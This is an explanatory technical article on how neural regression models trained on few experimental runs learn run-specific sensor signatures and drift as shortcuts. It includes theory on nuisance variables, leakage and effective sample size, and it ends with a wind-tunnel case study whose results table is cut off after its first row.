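# Shortcut learning from run-specific signatures in regression models trained on few experimental runs

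## Runs, nuisance variables and shortcuts

A regression model estimates a number, called the target, from other data. Engineers and scientists train neural networks to estimate physical quantities, such as flow speed, tool wear or the concentration of a substance in a tank, from sensors that do not measure them directly. Training requires recordings in which a reference instrument measured the true value of the target alongside the sensor signals. These recordings are expensive, and a wind tunnel, bearing test rig or fermenter may yield only a handful. A network trained on so few recordings may learn to recognise which recording a piece of data came from, or how far a sensor has drifted since the start, and base its estimates on that. The estimates then look accurate on other pieces of the same recordings but go wrong on a new recording.

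### From runs to windows

A run is one continuous experiment or recording session. A condition is the set of settings for a run, such as flow speed, feeding scheme or material. Several runs may share one condition. Neural networks need many examples, so researchers cut each run into short stretches called windows. Each window becomes one training or test sample with its own target value.

*Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to divide machine-monitoring data into windows. Each window covers a fixed number of consecutive time steps and takes the target value at its last step as its label. The next window begins a few steps later, often only one. If windows start one step apart, a recording of 10,000 time steps gives 9,901 windows of 100 steps each, although only 100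 would fit without overlap. Neighbouring windows then share 99 of their 100 steps. A recording can yield many windows even when they start further apart. Smith, Swift and colleagues (2026) obtained roughly 4,000 training windows from each 16-second wind-tunnel run in *Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements*.

Windows from one run look alike partly because they overlap, but even windows with gaps between them share whatever stayed constant during the recording, such as the sensor, its position, the operator and, for the most part, the weather. Other conditions often change slowly, so a window resembles one from a minute later more than one from another day. Successive time points in a recording are therefore not statistically independent, as The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* explains for recordings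 of brain activity. Because the sensor's mounting stays fixed within a run, ten thousand windows from four runs sample it only four times.

### What makes one run distinguishable from another

A nuisance variable is anything that affects the sensor data but is not the target. The term comes from the design of experiments. *Randomized block designs*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the operator, the time of day and the room temperature as examples, and says that all experiments have such factors. In its worked example, engineers process semiconductor wafers in a furnace and want to know how the dose of an implanted material affects electrical resistivity. The nuisance factor is the furnace run, because each run differs from the last and affects many process parameters.

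The pattern that nuisance variables leave in a run's data, and by which the run can be told from others, is its run signature. Several ordinary causes produce one:

- An ageing sensor loses sensitivity, so a later run has smaller readings for the same input.
- Temperature shifts a sensor's zero point and changes the stiffness of the glue or structure that holds it.
- Humidity alters some materials and the response of many gas sensors.
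- A sensor that someone removed and mounted again sits at a slightly different angle or pressure, which moves the resonances in a vibration signal.
- Background noise from a nearby pump or power supply adds its own frequencies.
- Operators differ in how they prepare a sample or start a machine.

Such signatures can be strong enough for a classifier to identify the run from the signals alone. *FactoryNet* (2026), which introduces a large dataset of industrial-robot recordings, reports results for classifiers trained to identify the session in which a robot performed a task. For a KUKA KR10 arm operating without faults, accuracy averaged 0.98 across five sessions, compared with 0.20 for guessing. It was still 0.95 after the researchers removed signal level, scale, duration and speed, which left little besides the shape of the waveform. Gross differences between some sessions, for example in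 the robot's program or the logging rate, made the task easier. But even for the two most similar sessions of a second robot, accuracy was well above chance.

In the same dataset, calendar day alone predicted whether an episode contained a fault with a score of 0.937, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a signature that reveals the day could serve as a shortcut for predicting faults. These classification results do not prove that a model trained for another task relies on the session's identity, but they suggest that rescaling each recording to the same level and spread, a common first precaution, leaves much of the signature in place.

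Drift is slow change in a sensor's output that the target does not cause. NIST's *Drift* lists heat build-up in the instrument during measurement as a frequent cause of short-term drift, and notes that drift rarely continues for long at the same rate and in the same direction. JCGM's *instrumental drift* defines the term more narrowly, as change in the instrument itself, and excludes the effect of any recognised outside influence, which would rule out a known change in room temperature. The distinction hardly matters for a neural network, because an ageing sensor and a warming one both leave a slow trend in the data, so the broader sense is more useful here.

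### How a signature can stand in for the target

In the simplest case, some feature of the signal sits at a different level in each run and so identifies the run, and each run has its own typical target value. For example, someone might remount a vibration sensor before each run, and the mounting might happen to be loosest in the run at 20 metres per second. A network that detects the loose mounting can then predict about 20 metres per second without using the vibration that the flow produces.

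Drift within a run instead lets the network infer how much time has passed. If the target also rises or falls steadily, the amount of drift tracks it. For example, a force sensor warms through an hour of cutting while the tool wears down, so its temperature error grows with the wear. Even unrelated quantities will often correlate if both change slowly. Meijer's satirical study, recounted in The Transmitter, relied on this effect to relate mouse brain activity to cryptocurrency prices.

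Some published targets make this error especially easy. Shamim and colleagues used a well-known recording of bearings run until failure, which included no measurements of wear. They therefore computed the remaining useful life, meaning the time left before failure, from position in the recording, giving row *i* of *n* the target 125 × (1 − *i*/*n*). They acknowledge that this is a proxy. Because the target falls linearly with time, any steady change in the signals predicts it, whether the change comes from bearing damage or a warming sensor.

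In a third case, the shortcut is not specific to any run. A nuisance variable may correlate with the target in every training run, for a reason that holds only under the training conditions. For example, the pump on a pipe rig heats the liquid as the flow rises, so temperature indicates flow until someone installs a cooler. The model can use this shortcut without recognising the run, and another run on the unmodified rig would show the same correlation. Once conditions change, the model fails in the same way as in the other cases.

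### Shortcuts

In all of these cases the network has learned a shortcut, a rule that predicts well on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named the phenomenon in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* and brought together earlier work that used other terms, including "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect". One of their examples is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes swapped places.

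Their medical example is closer to the problem of runs. A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-ray images had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token that the hospital placed in the image. It could then use each hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonably good predictions with little information about the lungs. In the same way, a regression model that learns the run-signature shortcut identifies the run and uses that run's average target to make predictions.

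Molecular biologists already knew a version of this problem as "batch effects", which are differences between groups of measurements that arise because a laboratory processed the groups on different days, with different staff or with different lots of reagents. They do the most harm when the batch coincides with the outcome under study. This happened with a serum test for ovarian cancer in the early 2000s. Disease status in the underlying data closely followed the day of processing, and the US Food and Drug Administration blocked the test pending further validation. Work on neural networks for sensor-like data is more recent. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) confirms that deep networks learn shortcuts at particular points of a time series, though again in classification.

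The score that a pure run-recognition rule can reach depends on the error measure. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign. Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large errors more weight. R² is one minus the ratio of the summed squared errors to the summed squared deviations of the target from its mean. It is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates that do only as well as always predicting the mean, and negative for estimates that do worse.

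The run-mean baseline is a predictor that identifies the run and returns that run's average training target. Suppose an engineer makes four runs at flow speeds of 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres per second, and within each run the speed varies evenly by up to half a metre per second around its setting. On unseen parts of these runs, the baseline has an MAE of 0.25 metres per second, an RMSE of about 0.29 and an R² above 0.999. The R² is this high because nearly all the variation in the target is between runs, and the baseline captures all of that variation. Within any single run, its R² is about zero. For a fifth run at 25 metres per second, the baseline can return only 10, 20, 30 or 40, so its error is at least about 5 metres per second.

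### Three kinds of test

Whether anyone notices the shortcut depends on which data the researchers set aside for testing.

| Test | Contents of the test set | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Within-run split | Other parts of the same runs that supplied the training data | How accurate is the model elsewhere in runs it has already seen? |
| Held-out-run test | Whole runs, with no part of them in the training data | How accurate is it on another run? |
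| Held-out-condition test | Runs made under conditions absent from training | How accurate is it when the conditions are new? |

A within-run split cannot expose any of the shortcuts above, because the training and test data share the same offset, drift and correlation. Holding out whole runs exposes an offset, and it exposes drift if the new run drifts differently. A correlation common to every run can be exposed only by testing on a condition that breaks it. Accuracy on conditions absent from training is called cross-condition generalisation. In a small campaign where every run has its own condition, holding out a run also holds out a condition, so it is impossible to tell from a poor score whether the new run or the new condition caused it.

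*Representing short-term movement to reveal animal identity and learning progress* (2026) reports a regression test on held-out runs, using recordings of animals moving through a maze. For each animal and recording day, the last session was used for testing and the one before it for validation, and all pieces of a session stayed in the same split. This gave 55 training, 30 validation and 30 test sessions. The main comparison covered 183,884 windows, but the number of test sessions is a better measure of the test's strength. One reference predictor was each animal's average training target, which is similar to the run-mean baseline. The test sessions came from the same six animals and five recording days as the training sessions, so the result applies to new sessions with familiar animals, and new animals would require a separate test.

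### Overfitting, leakage and distribution shift

Ordinary overfitting is the easiest related problem to distinguish from shortcut learning. Geirhos and colleagues classify the rules a model could learn by which tests they pass. An overfitted rule fits the training data but fails on new data drawn in the same way, whereas a shortcut fails only on systematically different data. With a within-run split, there may therefore be no gap between training and test error, which is the usual warning sign of overfitting. Stopping training when error is lowest on held-out parts of the same runs does not help either, because the shortcut lowers that error too.

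Leakage overlaps more with the present problem. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or pre-processed the data, and that usually inflates performance estimates. Their survey found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. One of their eight types is dependence between training and test samples, as when both come from the same patients. They count this dependence as leakage unless the scientific claim concerns data with the same dependence. A within-run split is therefore sound evidence for a claim about the missing minutes of a known run, but has leakage if the claim is about new runs. For bearing diagnosis, *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) accordingly recommends keeping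 all measurements from one bearing on the same side of the split.

A cruder kind of leakage occurs when researchers split overlapping windows at random, which puts near-copies of the same data in the training and test sets. Shamim and colleagues found that careless splitting could raise classification accuracy from a genuine 20–60% to 99.9%. Their remedy is to divide the recording into separate blocks before cutting any windows and to assign whole blocks to training or testing, which removes the near-copies. But with a single bearing run, the training and test blocks all come from the same run, so its signature remains available. Leakage is a fault in the evaluation, so removing it would expose the errors the shortcut causes but would not prevent a network from learning the shortcut.

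Distribution shift is the broadest of these terms and covers any difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on. When a shortcut fails, it is because the data have shifted, but models without shortcuts can fail under a shift too. For example, a network may have learned the true relation between vibration and flow speed up to 40 metres per second and still be wrong at 60, where it had no examples. A poor result on a held-out condition may therefore be due to a shortcut, but it does not prove that there is one.

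## Theory: why a few runs cannot separate target from signature

Whether a run signature can stand in for the target depends first on how many runs there are and in how many ways they differ. Suppose that an engineer makes *k* runs and holds the target constant during each. Besides the useful signal, the inputs include *d* nuisance channels. These are inputs such as room temperature or a sensor's zero offset, which have no connection with the target and keep one value throughout a run. A linear rule on these channels multiplies each by a weight and adds a constant, so it has *d* + 1 adjustable numbers. To fit a run exactly, the rule must satisfy

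*w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + … + *b* = *y*

where the *n*'s are that run's channel values and *y* is its target. Every window of a run gives the same equation, so there are *k* equations however many windows the engineer cuts. When *k* ≤ *d* + 1, these equations have a solution for any targets at all. The only proviso is that the channel values are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as two runs with identical values. With more runs than that, an exact solution exists only if the targets happen to allow one.

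Three runs and two nuisance channels are enough for an example.

| Run | Flow speed (m/s) | Room temperature (°C) | Sensor offset (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 23 | 1 |
| 3 | 30 | 21 | 10 |

Neither channel rises steadily with the speed, yet the rule "4 × temperature + 2 × offset − 74" gives the three speeds, 10, 20 and 30 m/s, exactly. In a fourth run at 15 m/s, with a temperature of 24 °C and an offset of 4 mV, the same rule gives 30 m/s, twice the true speed. If the engineer adds this run to the training data, no linear rule on the two channels fits all four runs. A third nuisance channel, such as humidity, would make an exact fit possible again.

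A rule based on the vibration that the flow produces would also fit the three runs exactly, as would any weighted average of the two rules, so training error gives no reason to choose one over another. Invariant risk minimization, which trains a model to use features with the same best predictor in every run, cannot reject the nuisance rule either, because that rule fits every run perfectly.

The target usually varies a little within each run, so the nuisance rule leaves a small error. This is why the run-mean baseline for the four wind-tunnel runs in the previous section had an R² above 0.999 rather than exactly 1. A neural network also needs fewer nuisance channels than a linear rule. If a single channel has a different value in each run, a network with one hidden layer of *k* − 1 rectified linear units, which output zero up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line, can fit a bent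 line through all *k* points. The condition *k* ≤ *d* + 1 therefore applies to linear rules but not to networks. With enough units, a network can memorise any number of runs, although a rule that zigzags through 16 unrelated points is more complicated than one that passes through three.

### Chance correlation between runs

A nuisance variable that correlates strongly with the target can serve as a shortcut even if it does not fit the runs exactly, and with few runs, strong correlations are common by chance. Suppose the nuisance takes an independent, normally distributed value in each of the *k* runs. Its correlation *r* with the run-level target then has a probability density proportional to (1 − *r*²) raised to the power (*k* − 4)/2, whatever the targets are. With four runs the power is zero, so every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. With three runs, values near −1 and 1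 are the most likely.

| Runs | Chance that one nuisance correlates above 0.8 in size | Chance that at least one of ten does | Average R² of a linear fit on three nuisances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.20 |

The last column follows from a standard result. When *d* independent normal nuisances have no relation to the target, a linear fit on all of them explains on average a share *d*/(*k* − 1) of the variation between runs. The share reaches 1 at *k* = *d* + 1, which is the exact fit derived above. Sixteen runs therefore protect well against any one nuisance but much less against many together. With ten nuisances, the average R² is still 0.67. The previous section listed six ordinary causes, but several of them, such as mounting and background noise, affect a signal in more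 than one way, so the number of nuisances can exceed six.

These figures assume that the nuisance is independent of the order of the runs. If an engineer increases the flow speed from run to run over an afternoon while the room warms, the run order, rather than chance, will make temperature and speed correlate almost perfectly.

### What the windows are worth

Cutting more windows from the same runs barely changes these odds. Survey statisticians, who face the same difficulty when they interview many people from a few villages, use a correction called the design effect:

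1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of windows per run and *ρ* is the correlation between any two windows of the same run. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *m* independent values divides the variance by *m*, but if every pair has correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average is larger by a factor equal to the design effect. Dividing the number of windows by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average.

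A dataset of 16 runs with 1,000 windows each and a within-run correlation of 0.9 has a design effect of 1 + 999 × 0.9 = 900.1, so its 16,000 windows carry about as much information as 18 independent observations. With 2,000 windows per run, the effective sample size is still about 18, because for long runs it approaches *k*/*ρ*, the number of runs divided by the within-run correlation. Doubling the number of runs to 32 raises it to about 36.

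The calculation applies to averages and to anything else that differs mainly between runs. It assumes the same correlation between all windows of a run, whereas in real recordings neighbouring windows are more alike than distant ones. It also understates how much can be learned from changes within a run. If the flow speed varies during a run while the mounting stays fixed, comparing two moments cancels the effect of the mounting, and more windows improve the estimate of how vibration depends on speed. An experiment that sweeps the target through its range in every run is therefore much more informative than one that holds it constant, provided no nuisance variable changes along with the target.

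### Drifting series

Nuisance variables that drift violate this proviso. Yule (1926) called such cases "nonsense-correlations" and illustrated them with England's death rate and its share of marriages held in the Church of England from 1866 to 1911. Both fell over the period, and their correlation was 0.95, according to the blog post *Nonsense! Correlations!* (2014).

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often this happens in regression. They simulated random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus an independent random step, and regressed one walk on others unrelated to it. Each walk had 50 values, and they repeated each experiment 100 times. With one unrelated input, the usual 5% significance test found a relationship in 76% of the regressions, and the average R², corrected for the number of inputs, was 0.26. With five inputs,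 the figures rose to 96% and 0.59. When they used the steps instead of the walks themselves, the test gave false positives 2% to 10% of the time, near the intended 5%.

The cause is again a shortage of independent observations. Granger and Newbold quote a formula for the variance of the correlation between two unrelated series of length *T*, in which each value is *φ* times the previous one plus a random shock: (1/*T*)(1 + *φ*²)/(1 − *φ*²). With 20 values and *φ* = 0.9, the variance is about 0.48, compared with 0.05 for 20 independent values, so the 20 values are worth about two independent ones. As long as *φ* is below 1, a longer recording solves the problem, because correlations between such series converge to zero as the length grows. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) starts from this known result.

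When *φ* equals 1, the series are random walks, and the correlation between two independent walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49 however long the recording is. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, extended this result to distance correlation, a measure between 0 and 1 that also detects curved relationships. Between independent walks, it averaged 0.51 at 50 time points and 0.50 at 5,000, where 82% of the pairs exceeded 0.3. Between the random steps used to build the walks, the average fell from 0.24 to 0.025 over the same range. A model flexible enough to fit curved relationships will therefore have a chance relationship to fit in most pairs of drifting series.

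More runs help if the drift is independent in each. Two unrelated random walks are as likely to correlate negatively as positively, so the probability that the correlation has the same sign in every run is 1/8 for four runs and about 1 in 33,000 for 16. When the signs differ, a rule that uses the drift in one run fails in another, which raises the training error if both runs are included. But many drifts are not independent across runs. In the tool-wear example from the previous section, if the force sensor starts every run cold, its temperature error grows with the wear each time, and adding runs of the same kind does not remove the shortcut.

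### The order in which gradient descent learns

When several rules fit the training data, the training method determines which one the network learns. Neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For a linear model, a short calculation gives the order in which gradient descent fits different patterns.

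Let the inputs have mean zero, the loss be half the mean squared error, and all weights start at zero. Choose one of the principal directions of the inputs, which are combinations of channels that do not correlate with each other, and call its variance *v* and its covariance with the target *c*. A step of size *η* changes the weight *w* along this direction by *η*(*c* − *vw*). The final value is *c*/*v*, and each step multiplies the remaining distance to it by 1 − *ηv*. After *t* steps the weight has covered a fraction

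1 − (1 − *ηv*)^*t*

of the way. With a step size of 0.005, a direction with variance 100 is 99.9% learned after ten steps, while a direction with variance 1 is 5% learned.

A run offset can easily be the direction with the larger variance. Suppose flow speed has a standard deviation of 1 between runs and 0.1 within each run. One channel equals the speed at every moment, and a second is a run offset that happens to equal ten times the run's average speed. The correct rule puts a weight of 1 on the flow channel and 0 on the offset, and gradient descent eventually reaches it. But with a step size of 0.01, two steps bring the weights to about 0.01 on the flow channel and 0.10 on the offset. The offset then supplies 99% of the prediction for each run's average. R² is already 0.99, although the model hardly follows changes within a run. The remaining correction lies along a direction with a variance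 of only about 0.01, so gradient descent needs roughly 7,000 more steps to complete half of it.

If the speed did not vary within runs, this slow correction would not happen. The model would stay at its first solution, in which the offset's share of the prediction is the offset's variance divided by the combined variance of the two channels.

Noise in the flow channel makes the problem worse, because even the best fit to the training data then relies on the offset. The offset gives each run's average without noise. If the flow channel has random noise with twice the spread of the within-run variation, training error is lowest with a weight of 0.2 on that channel and the offset supplying the other 80% of the run average. Neither longer training nor more windows would change this.

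Early in training, the model therefore relies more on a run offset than on the useful signal if the offset varies more, and gives the offset little weight if it varies much less. Engineers usually rescale each channel to the same variance before training, which in the example cuts the offset's early share from 99% to half. But a temperature change often affects many channels at once. If 20 rescaled channels share the offset and only one responds to the flow, the offset's early share is 20/21, or about 95%.

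A deep network's features change as it trains, so the calculation is only a guide to the early part of its training. It still explains why early stopping does not prevent shortcut learning. A model stopped as soon as its error levels off has fitted little besides the large differences between runs.

### Ridge penalties

To prevent overfitting, engineers often add a ridge penalty (a constant *λ* times the sum of the squared weights) to the loss. Its effect is similar to early stopping. It shrinks the weight along a principal direction with variance *v* to *v*/(*v* + *λ*) of its unpenalised value, so weights along directions with little variance shrink the most.

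Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyze how this affects shortcuts in linear regression. Each input has a core feature, which determines the target, and a spurious feature, which is only correlated with the core feature. To measure how much a trained model relies on the spurious feature, they replace only the core feature with one from an unrelated sample and compute *C*, the covariance between the model's output for this mixed input and the original target. For a flow sensor, this would mean combining the vibration from one window with the temperature from another and checking whether the estimate still follows the speed that went with the temperature. If the model ignores the spurious feature, *C* is zero. They also show that a large *C* guarantees errors once the correlation breaks. If outputs and targets both have mean zero and variance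 1, the mean squared error on mixed inputs is at least 2 − 2√(1 − *C*²), which is 0.27 when *C* is 0.5.

With no penalty, *C* is zero on average, because ordinary least squares recovers the true weights apart from random error and the true weight on the spurious feature is zero. A penalty changes this, as a case with one core and one spurious channel shows. Give both channels variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and let the target equal the core channel. With unlimited data, Bombari and Mondelli's formula reduces to

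*C* = 0.81*λ* / ((1 + *λ*)² − 0.81)

At *λ* = 0 this is zero. It rises to 0.20 at *λ* = 0.1 and peaks at 0.28 near *λ* = 0.44. It rises because two moderate weights on correlated channels have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight, so the penalty moves part of the prediction to the spurious channel. By *λ* = 10 it has fallen to 0.07, but only because the penalty has shrunk all the model's outputs.

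With unlimited data, an engineer would set *λ* to zero. With limited data and noisy targets, the unpenalised weights contain random error, and a small penalty removes more error than it adds. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the test loss on data like the training data therefore falls at first as *λ* increases from zero. They also prove that, for uncorrelated core inputs of equal variance and enough samples per input, *C* is positive and still rising at the penalty that minimises this loss. Choosing *λ* by validation on similar data thus selects a model that uses the shortcut to some degree. A smaller penalty would reduce *C* but raise the validation error.

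Their upper bound on *C* increases with the largest variance of the spurious feature in any one direction, which agrees with the gradient-descent calculation. They tested this on photographs of boats and trucks, where the background was the spurious feature. Spreading the background's variance more evenly across its directions lowered *C*.

Bombari and Mondelli studied a random-features model, a neural network with one very wide hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random starting values. They prove that it gives nearly the same predictions as a linear regression with a different ridge penalty. This effective penalty is positive even if the engineer sets none, so some reliance on the spurious feature remains. In their experiments, a fully trained two-layer network also had a clearly positive *C* at almost no penalty.

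This is the closest theory to the problem of runs, since it concerns regression with squared error, but two of its assumptions are too favourable for real sensor data. It assumes that the model has a complete core feature, with noise only in the target, and the noisy flow channel above shows how much worse the results can be when the core feature is noisy too. It also assumes that every training sample has its own independent spurious feature. When the nuisance channels and the target are constant within each run and *k* ≤ *d* + 1, the core and spurious parts are exactly collinear, so the unpenalised solution is no longer unique and *C* is no longer guaranteed to be zero.

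### How many runs a learner needs

Learning theorists have asked how many domains a model must be trained on before it works on a new one, where a domain is a distribution of inputs and targets. A run corresponds to a domain if each run has its own nuisance values. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume that domains are independent draws from a fixed population and that at least one rule available to the learner has reasonably low error on all of them. The learner has to find a rule whose error is below a threshold *τ* on nearly every new domain.

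Their answer depends on a quantity they call the domain shattering dimension. For a chosen margin *α*, the available rules shatter a set of domains if, for every subset, some rule has an error below *τ* − *α* on each domain in the subset and above *τ* on each of the others. The dimension, *G*, is the size of the largest set that the rules shatter. A large *G* means that a rule's success on some domains reveals little about how it will do on the rest.

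The equations at the start of this section put a lower limit on *G* for sensor data. A model can add a linear function of *d* nuisance channels to the correct rule. For any *d* + 1 runs in general position, the weights can make this function zero on any subset of the runs and large on the rest. The available rules therefore shatter those runs, so *G* is at least *d* + 1.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, after training on *n* domains, the share of new domains on which the rule fails is at most of the order

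(*G* log² *n* + log(1/*δ*)) / *n*

where *δ* is the probability that the guarantee itself fails. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better in general, although its proof adds a few artificial domains and uses a slightly stricter error threshold. With ten nuisance channels and 16 runs, *G*/*n* is already about 0.7 before the logarithm and an unspecified constant, so the theorem promises nothing useful. At the other extreme, if the domains hardly differ, *G* is 1 and a single domain can be enough.

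The upper bound applies to a learner that minimises its error on the worst training domain. Ordinary training minimises the average error, which can favour a rule that does badly on many domains. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, one rule has an error of 0.3 on every domain, and another has no error on half of them and 0.5 on the rest. Ordinary training selects the second rule because its average error is only 0.25, even though its error exceeds 0.3 on half the domains. They prove their results for yes-or-no labels but note that the method and the upper-bound analysis carry over to regression. The guarantee covers only new runs from the same population as the training runs, so it does not extend to flow speeds outside the range from which the engineer chose the training speeds.

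Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, gives a criterion for the number of samples needed from each domain. One part of this number is inversely proportional to the number of domains, and the other is fixed. With Zheng's illustrative constants and an error tolerance of 0.1, the criterion requires about 280 samples per domain with four domains, 108 with 16, and never fewer than 50. A separate bound for new domains adds a term for the difference between the training and test distributions. More data from the training domains need not reduce this term.

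The proof of the criterion, however, assumes that the best single rule for all the domains fits them at least as well, on average, as each domain's own best rule, when the reverse is true. Two domains with identical inputs and opposite labels are a counterexample. Any single rule is wrong half the time across the two, yet the bound on its excess error falls towards zero as the samples increase. The trade-off between domains and samples may still hold under stronger assumptions, but this proof does not establish it.

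Zheng's analysis also uses yes-or-no labels, and Zheng notes that a regression target would first need to be rescaled to between 0 and 1. The analysis includes no experiment, and it assumes that samples within a domain are independent, which overlapping windows are not.

### Narrow datasets with wide gaps between them

The most direct experimental test of these ideas comes from robotics. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied models that control a robot arm from camera images and, in most cases, a written instruction. Developers train such models on collections of smaller datasets from different laboratories, each with its own cameras, backgrounds and tasks, much as each run has its own nuisance values. Xing and colleagues argue that shortcuts arise because each dataset has little variety and the datasets differ widely from one another.

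Their first proposition concerns two equally large datasets. Each includes a task-relevant factor *u*, such as the position of an object, and an irrelevant factor *v*, such as the camera angle. The two factors are independent within each dataset, and neither takes any value in one dataset that it also takes in the other. Across the combined data, *u* and *v* are then dependent, because either one reveals the dataset. To measure the dependence, Xing and colleagues use normalised mutual information, which is 0 for independent factors and 1 when each determines the other. They prove that it equals

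4 / (*D* + 4)

where *D* adds up the variety of both factors within both datasets, measured as entropy in bits. If each factor has one fixed value per dataset, *D* is 0 and the result is 1. If each factor takes eight equally likely values in each dataset, *D* is 12 and the result falls to 0.25.

The fall is partly an effect of the normalisation, since the mutual information itself stays at exactly one bit, the amount needed to tell two datasets apart. With more variety within each dataset, a model can still identify which dataset a sample came from, but it must learn more beyond that identity, so the shortcut alone leaves more of the target unexplained. Sweeping the flow speed within every run has the same benefit.

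A second proposition, that the dependence has an upper limit that falls to zero as the datasets share more values, is false as stated. Suppose that both factors can be 0 or 1 in both datasets, but that each is 0 in 99% of the first dataset and in 1% of the second. All values are shared, so the stated limit is zero, but the normalised mutual information is 0.86. Shared values help only if they are reasonably common in both datasets. One brief spell at 20 metres per second in an otherwise slow run would do little to separate speed from mounting.

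Xing and colleagues also calculate the first gradient step for a linear model and find that it grows in proportion to the gap between the datasets. If the camera angles lie much further apart than the object positions, the model learns the angles first, as the flow model above first learned the offset.

They tested the argument in simulation with two datasets, each pairing one range of camera angles with its own set of object positions, and swapped the pairings at test time. They trained three models: Diffusion Policy, which uses only images; MiniVLA, which also reads instructions; and π0, a larger model that its developers had already trained on extensive robot data. When each dataset covered a narrow range of angles and the gap between the two ranges was wide, all three models relied completely on the camera angle and never succeeded on the swapped pairings. Widening the ranges or narrowing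 the gap reduced the shortcut and produced some successes. More object positions helped MiniVLA and π0, which both read instructions, but not Diffusion Policy.

Adding runs may not help if each target value has its own signature. Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle, and MiniVLA's success on new combinations dropped to zero. The extra angles had created ten small datasets instead of two. An engineer who remounts the sensor for every new flow speed makes the same mistake, because each speed then has its own mounting.

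Xing and colleagues repeated the test on a real arm with π0, using two cameras and two objects. Both objects lay on the table in every demonstration, but each camera recorded the arm being told to move only one of them, in 20 demonstrations per camera. When they paired each object with the other camera, the model succeeded in 20% of trials, and human raters scored its reliance on the shortcut at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then added demonstrations of a third object, filmed by both cameras. Success on the swapped pairings of the first two objects rose to 75%, and the shortcut score fell to 0. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other camera's position helped less, with 55% success and a score of 0.15. Each condition had about ten trials, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the improvement from the third object is large.

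The models in these experiments produce arm movements, and the tests counted completed tasks instead of measuring prediction error. Diffusion Policy and π0 do output continuous values, so they are closer to regression than to classification. In a wind tunnel, the equivalent of the third object would be one flow speed recorded under both sensor mountings, so that a model could no longer infer the speed from the mounting alone.

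## A wind-tunnel study with sixteen runs

Smith and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories trained a neural network to estimate the velocity of a hypersonic flow from vibrations inside a vehicle's skin. A shortcut is likely in theory because the data came from few runs, each run supplied thousands of windows, and the velocity stayed constant in most runs. The mean velocity error was 0.21% on held-out parts of the runs. The network's accuracy on a new run is unknown, because every run supplied both training and test data.

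Sandia's *Aeroshell Skin-based Navigation for Inertial Navigation Enhancement* (2026), a pending patent, describes using sensors of this kind to help vehicles navigate without GPS. Such vehicles add up measured accelerations to obtain velocity and position, so small errors accumulate, and a separate velocity estimate would limit them. In this intended use, each flight would be a new run, at pressures and temperatures that engineers had not set.

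### The experiment

Smith and colleagues tested a hollow stainless-steel cone, 0.517 metres long, with walls 12.7 millimetres thick. Its inner surface had eight rows of piezoelectric tiles, which produce a voltage when they deform, and they used one row of 48 tiles. Gas flowing over the cone forms a boundary layer, a thin region slowed by the surface, and turbulence there makes the wall vibrate. In each of 16 runs, at Mach 5 or Mach 8 (five or eight times the speed of sound in the moving gas), they sampled the tile voltages 250,000 times a second for 16 seconds.

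In seven runs, Z-1 to Z-7, the cone pointed straight into the flow. Conditions were constant in four of these, and the velocity changed continuously in Z-4, Z-5 and Z-7. The other nine runs, NZ-1 to NZ-9, had a nonzero angle of attack, the angle between the cone's axis and the flow. The angle stayed at 9° in three of them and moved through 0°, ±3°, ±6° and ±8.5° in the other six. None of the nine included a changing velocity, because changing the velocity and the angle together might have overloaded the tunnel. The velocity was therefore roughly constant in 13 of the 16 runs.

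Each window lasted 16 milliseconds and held 4,000 readings from each of the 48 tiles, or 192,000 in all. The network had about 200,000 adjustable parameters and was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small filters at every point in time and along the row of tiles. Smith and colleagues trained one version on the Z runs to estimate velocity. They trained another on the NZ runs to estimate two components of velocity, from which they calculated its magnitude and the angle.

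They used the middle 10% of every run for testing, 10% near the two ends for validation, and the rest for training. They cut the windows after this split, so no test window overlapped a training window. Each run supplied 100 test windows. They smoothed the network's estimates with a moving median of six consecutive estimates, which together span about a tenth of a second.

| Error on the test blocks | Velocity, Z runs (m/s) | Velocity, NZ runs (m/s) | Angle of attack (degrees) |
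|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, unfiltered | 2.68 | 2.82 | 0.50 |
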